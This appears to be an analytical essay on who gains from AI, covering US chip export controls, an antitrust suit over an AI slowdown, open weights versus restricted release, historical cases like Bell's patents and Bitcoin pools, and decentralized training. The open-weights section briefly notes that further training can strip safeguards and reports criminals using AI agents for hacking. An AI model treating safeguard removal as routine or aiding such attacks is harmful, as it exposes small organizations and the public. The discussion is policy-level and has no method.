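Export controls on chips are meant to keep followers from catching up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are practical because so few companies make the chips. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

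US export controls have affected Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first version of the rules. The US government banned sales of that chip to China as well in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The controls' effect on the gap in capability is less clear. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones under the controls, though the gap might have been smaller without them. Leading American developers also have more compute partly because they have far more revenue and investment. Scarce compute gave Chinese developers a strong reason to distill American models, find efficient methods and use domestic chips.

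The controls may matter more as AI does more of the research. A follower that copies or steals an excellent model can run only as many AI researchers as its chips allow. If two developers have the same model, but one can run 100,000 copies and the other 10,000, the first still has ten times the research staff. In the simulations of two economies, restricting hardware worked much better against leads that depended on hardware than against leads that came from self-improvement.

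Controls that keep chips from China could affect a country such as Kenya mainly through price. They leave more chips for other buyers in the short run, but they also limit the supply of cheap Chinese AI services. If China responds by building its own large chip industry, other countries could eventually have a second supplier.

### Competition law

Antitrust law can keep access open by stopping large companies from cutting off rivals or agreeing to hold products back. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

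An agreement among the leading AI developers to slow down could protect the public and also raise the developers' profits. If they all cut their spending on computing for research and future models by a third, Anthropic's spending would fall from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue to 40, and none of its main rivals would pull ahead. Customers would wait longer for better models. Developers outside the agreement, including the Chinese ones, would use the time to catch up, which limits how long the agreement could stay profitable.

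Antitrust law may also discourage useful cooperation. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, which suggests the risk of lawsuits was already limiting what they would talk about. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

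Guidance seems the better option for keeping access open. It could state that companies may share test results and warn one another about attacks, while agreements on prices, customers or release dates could still be challenged. A law that required every developer to wait 60 days would also reduce the need for private agreements on timing.

### Open weights and the security case for restriction

An open-weight model gives the most people the most freedom, including the freedom to build a competing product. The publisher earns nothing from copies that others run and doesn't see how people use them, so it gives up much of the deployment–learning loop and the reinvestment loop.

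Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, nobody can cut off their access to it, whereas Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 user at once. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with further training.

Finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Anthropic says defenders can no longer check, report and fix flaws as fast as AI can find them. A sudden wide release of a much better model could therefore help attackers first, even if defenders outnumbered them. Safeguards reduce the risk, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible for any model to resist every attempt to bypass them.

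Attackers are already using widely available AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. AI made attacks that used known methods faster, cheaper and more persistent.

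Lowering the cost of attacks can by itself do a lot of harm. Suppose a criminal expects to make an average of $500 from attacking a small clinic. The clinic is safe if the attack takes $1,000 worth of skilled work, but if AI brings the cost down to $50, it becomes a target, along with thousands of others that can't afford security staff.

The case for restriction is even stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, because a company can usually repair a hacked network but nobody can recall a pathogen after it spreads. If a model could help someone make one, a single misuse might outweigh years of benefits from open access. Anthropic restricts its models' advanced biology skills as well as their hacking skills, and lets vetted life-science researchers apply separately for access.

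One reply is that defenders need access too. The British agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and AI can help small organizations follow it. Restricting access could leave them with weaker tools than criminals have.

A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how many defenders get access. Suppose attackers get a comparable model after six months. If the chosen defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 53 percent will be left by then. If wider access doubles the rate to 20 percent, 26 percent will be left. Each added user also increases the chance that the model or its findings leak, so the best number is somewhere between a few dozen organizations and everyone.

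In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. A developer's head start is therefore temporary, and the developer wastes it by denying defenders access to its model.

The other main reply is that restricting access gives power to whoever grants it. Stead and Hobbs include unequal access to the most advanced models among the ways a small group could gain extreme power, and note that a government could seize control of AI systems through policy or force. An official who decides which companies get the best model could reward political allies. A developer could keep the model from a competitor and call it a safety measure. Even without corruption, the arrangement can favor large, familiar organizations over small or foreign ones.

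Unlike the security argument, which is about harm by many people with modest power, this reply is about harm by a few people with great power. For hacking skills, the evidence from 2026 favors releasing models in stages and giving more defenders access quickly. Public criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would make it harder to abuse the power to choose users. Anthropic's October program is closer to this than its original list of partners because any qualifying security team can apply, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

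Restricting access to a model does little to limit skills that freely available models already have. The case for keeping weights closed is much stronger for skills far beyond those of freely available models, especially in biology. That case weakens as open models catch up, but only if defenses have improved in the meantime.

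## Technical design, policy and incentives: which has decided the outcome before

Access rules are one of several influences on who gains from a technology. Design is what a system makes technically possible, and at what cost. Policy is what law and public bodies require, forbid or pay for. Incentives are what people and firms find worthwhile, given the design and the rules. An email standard that lets anyone run a mail server is design, and a law requiring messaging companies to connect with their rivals would be policy. A firm that has Google run its email because filtering spam is tedious is responding to incentives.

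A single case rarely shows how much each factor mattered, because the effect of one depends on the others. Suppose a small firm can offer an AI service only if it has both a model and the chips to run it. Publishing a model's weights would then let firms that already have chips offer the service, but not firms without chips.

To isolate one factor, researchers look for two groups that are alike except that a change reaches only one of them:

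$$\text{effect}=(\text{change in the affected group})-(\text{change in the comparison group}).$$

If newly licensed patents go from 10 citations a year to 15 while similar unlicensed patents go from 10 to 12, licensing accounts for 3 of the 5 extra citations, provided citations to both groups would otherwise have risen equally. This comparison works well for laws because they take effect on a known date and cover only some firms or technologies. A technical design often reaches everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group.

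### Email, chat and the web

Email runs on open standards, and anyone can set up a server that exchanges mail with all the others. Nottingham explains in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that many organizations now delegate the job to large providers, because defenses against spam have become so complicated that running a server takes expertise. The large providers also decide for themselves which mail looks like spam. If one of them rejects a small provider's messages, the small provider's users can't reach many of their correspondents, and the provider has little recourse.

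The chat standard XMPP lets users of one service talk to users of another, but only if both operators allow it, and many of the largest operators didn't. They could use the free standard and still keep their customers inside a single service.

Policy has sometimes made concentration worse. Large websites grew through network effects, although early enthusiasts had expected the web to decentralize publishing and trade. Nottingham notes that these sites also secured legal bans on connecting to their services without permission, which made the sites harder to leave.

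He concludes that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but are not sufficient, and that legal requirements "show more promise". His evidence is a set of examples, without market shares or a comparison group, so it can't show that open design had no effect. Email might be more concentrated without open design. A Gmail user can move to another provider and still write to everyone on Gmail, which users of most chat apps can't do.

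Design has also succeeded outright in at least one of his examples, the encryption of web traffic. Network operators could once read and alter the web pages that passed through their equipment, but now they see only basic routing information. Encryption may have succeeded where XMPP did not because it doesn't need the network operator's cooperation, whereas connecting two chat services requires the consent of the company with the most to lose.

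### Bitcoin mining pools

Bitcoin's design is more open than email's, since no operator can turn a newcomer away. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and one wins about every ten minutes. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's computing power, or hashrate.

A small Bitcoin miner working alone with a millionth of the hashrate would wait an average of 19 years for its first reward. A pool that combines a quarter of the hashrate wins about 36 times a day and can pay every member a little each time. Joining doesn't raise a miner's average income, but it makes that income much steadier. In return, the pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into the block. Control over that choice has become concentrated, even though the machines still belong to many separate owners.

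The table's figures for 2017 and 2023 come from *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025), and the latest figures from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

| Date | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| Latest week available, 2026 | 48% | 85% |

In that week of 2026, Foundry had 26.6 percent, AntPool 21.0, F2Pool 16.4, ViaBTC 9.8 and SpiderPool 7.0. About 20 weeks earlier, Hashrate Index had Foundry at 31.6 percent and AntPool at 15.3. Their combined share barely changed because AntPool gained about as much as Foundry lost.

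These shares probably understate the concentration. According to b10c, several smaller pools appear to relay AntPool's work under their own names. If they are counted as part of AntPool, six pools mined 96 to 99 percent of blocks over the two years to April 2025. If the same pools still relay AntPool's work, its group had about 32 percent in the 2026 figures. A pool with 40 percent would have a roughly even chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks, which could let it rewrite recent transactions.

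Engineers have designed a remedy called Stratum V2, a newer protocol for communication between pools and miners that lets each miner choose the transactions for its own blocks. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* reports that seven pools with about 75 percent of the hashrate joined the protocol's working group in May 2026, but that only two pools were using it in production by mid-year. The largest pools have so far had little reason to adopt it.

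China's 2021 ban on mining shows how much policy can change the same system. In the mining map reproduced in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), China's share of hashrate fell from as much as 44 percent to zero in June and July 2021, then returned to 22 percent in August. The map locates miners by internet address, so some may have kept mining in China while hiding their location. The ban affected the pools less dramatically. The two largest held around 35 percent of hashrate from 2019 to 2022, and their share rose steeply later.

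### Free licenses to Bell's patents

The Bell System, owned by AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In 1949 the US government sued to separate the two. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied against a breakup, and the 1956 settlement kept the company intact. But it required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked, and barred it from entering any business outside telecommunications.

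This makes the settlement an unusually good test, because it changed the price of the technology without changing the structure of the company. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues matched 4,533 of the patents to 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. They counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group. Inventors who build on a patent have to cite it even if it is free to use, so citations are a reasonable measure of follow-on invention, though they don't show whether anyone sold a product.

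Over five years, citations to Bell's patents rose 17 percent, or by about 1,000, relative to the matched patents. The increase was 32 percent among young and small companies and individual inventors, and about 6 percent among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, so the difficulty of negotiating with Bell may have kept small firms out as much as the fee did. Companies that did not benefit from the settlement did not start citing Bell's patents more, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technology is unlikely to explain the increase.

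Licensing made no measurable difference within the telephone equipment industry. All of the increase came from other industries, where 58 percent of the patents had their main use. A company could now make a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. Watzinger and colleagues found the same difference between industries in the version they published in 2020.

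A second lawsuit did break up the company. From January 1984, seven independent regional companies ran the local networks and had to give every long-distance carrier equal access. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that American patenting in telecommunications rose 19 percent relative to similar technologies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's patenting fell by about 24 percent, but its number of important patents did not fall, and other companies more than made up for the loss.

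The breakup changed incentives in a way that free licenses had not. The regional companies no longer gained from buying equipment from Western Electric, their former sister company, and its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

These two events don't establish that breakups work and licensing doesn't, even where one company controls the customers, because they were 28 years apart and electronics changed enormously in between. The breakup also came after decades of regulation and after the free licenses, so the 19 percent increase measures only what the breakup added to them. Nobody knows what a breakup in 1956 would have done without the licenses. Watzinger and Schnitzer did find a similar increase of 15 percent in oil-related patenting after the 1911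 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against rival refiners.

### German chemistry in American hands

During the First World War, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from enemy owners, mostly German. Between 1919 and 1926, a foundation acting for the government licensed 727 of them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) followed nearly 130,000 American patents from 1875 to 1939. They divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent.

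American inventors later obtained 20 to 25 percent more patents in the licensed fields than expected from the comparison with other fields. French inventors, who couldn't use the licenses, showed no such increase. The chemical company Du Pont's own licenses raised its patenting about four times as much as licenses to other firms did, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to make the product.

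That learning took time, and the full effect appeared only after eight or nine years. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process.

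Tariffs also protected the American chemical industry in these years. They covered licensed and unlicensed fields alike, so they can't explain the difference between the two, but the study still measures the effect of licensing in a protected market. Without tariffs, German firms might have undersold the newcomers before they had learned the processes.

Opponents of compulsory licensing worry that it discourages the original inventors. In this case, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was associated with 28 percent more invention in Germany. New competition may have pushed German firms to do more research, but these firms had no particular reason to expect another confiscation. A standing rule that forced every leading AI developer to license each new model could affect investment much more, because investors would plan for it.

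### Bringing electricity to American farms

In 1930, almost every American city and major town had electricity, but only 10 percent of farms did. Private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for these lines, and by 1950 more than 90 percent of farms had power.

*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) financed power lines to farms. The REA offered 25-year loans at about 3 percent interest when similar loans cost 6 percent. Most private utilities still didn't take part because the REA insisted on low electricity rates, so 90 percent of the money went to farmer-owned cooperatives. Many states had no legal form for such organizations, so the REA wrote a model law, which 23 of them had passed by 1940.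 By then the loans had paid for over 250,000 miles of line serving more than 956,000 farms. Nearly all borrowers repaid on time.

This case involved both policy and technical design. Electricity was already half a century old, but the REA's engineers redesigned the lines. They doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, which cut the cost of a mile from $2,000 to $850. A typical project had about 3.2 customers per mile, so if they paid for the line over 25 years, the redesign cut each customer's share from about $25 a year to about $11, before interest.

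| Cost of a mile of line | Loan at 6 percent | Loan at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $49 | $36 |
| $850 | $21 | $15 |

Starting from the old design and ordinary interest, low-interest loans alone save $13 a year and the new design alone saves $28. With the new design, low-interest loans save only about $6 more, so how much of the saving is credited to each depends on which is counted first. By these figures, the design mattered more than the interest rate, but the engineers worked for a public agency, which had a reason to cut costs that private utilities evidently lacked.

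Kitchens and Fishback compared changes over time in counties that had borrowed different amounts, allowing for their distance from the existing grid. The loans raised crop output and productivity and slowed the decline in farmland values, but did little for the rest of the local economy. The study doesn't measure how many farms would have had electricity by 1950 anyway. The share of farms with electricity had tripled from a very low base between 1925 and 1930 without the program.

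Running a power line past a house also doesn't guarantee that the household will use electricity. In *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 41 communities that the grid had reached up to ten years earlier. Nearly half of the households still had no connection, and even directly under the lines, only slightly more than 80 percent had electricity. Connected households used little of it. American farmers had pumps, milking machines and chicken-coop heaters that earned back the cost of the power, but many Rwandan households may have had no comparable equipment to run or no money to buy it.

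### Open weights without the chips

Publishing a model's weights, like the Bell licenses, removes the need for permission. It gives people more than the German patents did, because a downloaded model works immediately, whereas the American chemists couldn't follow the patents' instructions. But building the next model still takes know-how that the weights don't contain, and an eight-year wait to learn it would be too long in a field where models become outdated within months.

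The cost of compute also remains an obstacle. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that even American policy on open weights treats compute as a limiting input. A follower that has free weights but no chips is in much the same position as a farmer who was allowed to buy electricity but had no power line to the farm.

The Bell case also suggests where forced openness would help most. If a law required Google to publish the weights of its Gemini models, a company that makes hospital software could build on them immediately. A company competing with the assistant inside Gmail would still lack access to people's mail, and might have to rent chips from Google. If the pattern of 1956 held, new products would appear mainly in markets that Google doesn't control. The comparison is imperfect, because customers can reach a rival chatbot much more easily than they could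 connect a rival's telephone.

### Whether training over many sites changes this

Large data centers are partly a technical necessity. *Agora* (2026) lists three assumptions behind centralized training: very fast connections between chips, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. A model too large for one chip has to be split among many that work in step, so the slowest chip or connection holds up the rest.

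One full update to a model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes about three seconds over a 400-gigabit data center link and more than three hours over a 100-megabit internet connection. Participants training over the internet can shorten this delay by communicating less. If each one trains alone for 100 steps and then sends an update compressed a hundredfold, the delay falls to a little over a second per step. However, their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

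*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that these methods allow two arrangements. A large company can link several of its own data centers, or volunteers and small firms can train a model together over the internet with no one in central control, and only the second arrangement spreads control over training.

The large companies' choices show how much incentives matter. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a feasible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. If they spread training across sites, it will be because power is hard to get in one place, and a single company will still own each result.

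The best evidence for the open version is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join without approval. The model far outperforms earlier ones trained this way and is broadly competitive with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on a central cluster. This is a technical achievement, but Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, about two and a half years earlier. By comparison, open-weight models from ordinary data centers trail the frontier by only months.

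The gap between decentralized and frontier training runs could close quickly if enough people contributed hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the compute behind decentralized projects is growing about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the largest internet runs were a thousand times smaller than frontier runs and both rates continued, they would catch up in a little over four years. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that developers of decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade.

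If that's right, the main obstacle is shifting from design to incentives. Owners of good chips can already rent them to AI companies, so a decentralized project has to offer them something better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters, and calls for standard comparisons of the dollar cost of training on each kind of infrastructure. Without them, nobody can say at what model size, if any, training over the internet is cheaper. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) also describes slow participants and network delays as continuing technical obstacles when training crosses institutions.

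Paying participants could attract the hardware, as it did for Bitcoin, and might then concentrate control in the same way. Participants who want steady income could hand control of their machines to a few operators, and whoever writes the software and checks the contributions would also have influence.

If training could be spread over thousands of ordinary sites instead of a few large, visible facilities, policy would also be weaker. A government would find it harder to monopolize training, and harder to stop it if the model were dangerous.

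### Why the three can't be ranked

The best-measured effects in these cases all come from policy, partly because policy is the easiest factor to measure. The Bell and German studies have comparison groups, while the accounts of email and Bitcoin mostly describe what happened after a design came into use, without a similar system that lacked the design for comparison. Open protocols may have had large effects that this kind of evidence doesn't capture.

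The outcomes can't be compared on one scale either, since they include a 17 percent rise in patent citations, a doubling in the number of electrified farms and a 48 percent share for two mining pools. The policies also depended partly on the technology. Bell avoided a breakup in 1956 because its research had made the Defense Department an ally. A leading AI developer whose models matter to national security might gain similar protection.

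An experiment could answer the narrower question of what helps small teams build useful AI products. Where qualified teams outnumber the available machines, a public compute program could use a lottery to give each team computing time, help with adapting an open-weight model, both, or neither. If teams with both achieved much more than the two separate gains added together, publishing weights and funding compute would be far more useful together than as alternatives. A program of that size couldn't test what would let small teams catch the leader.
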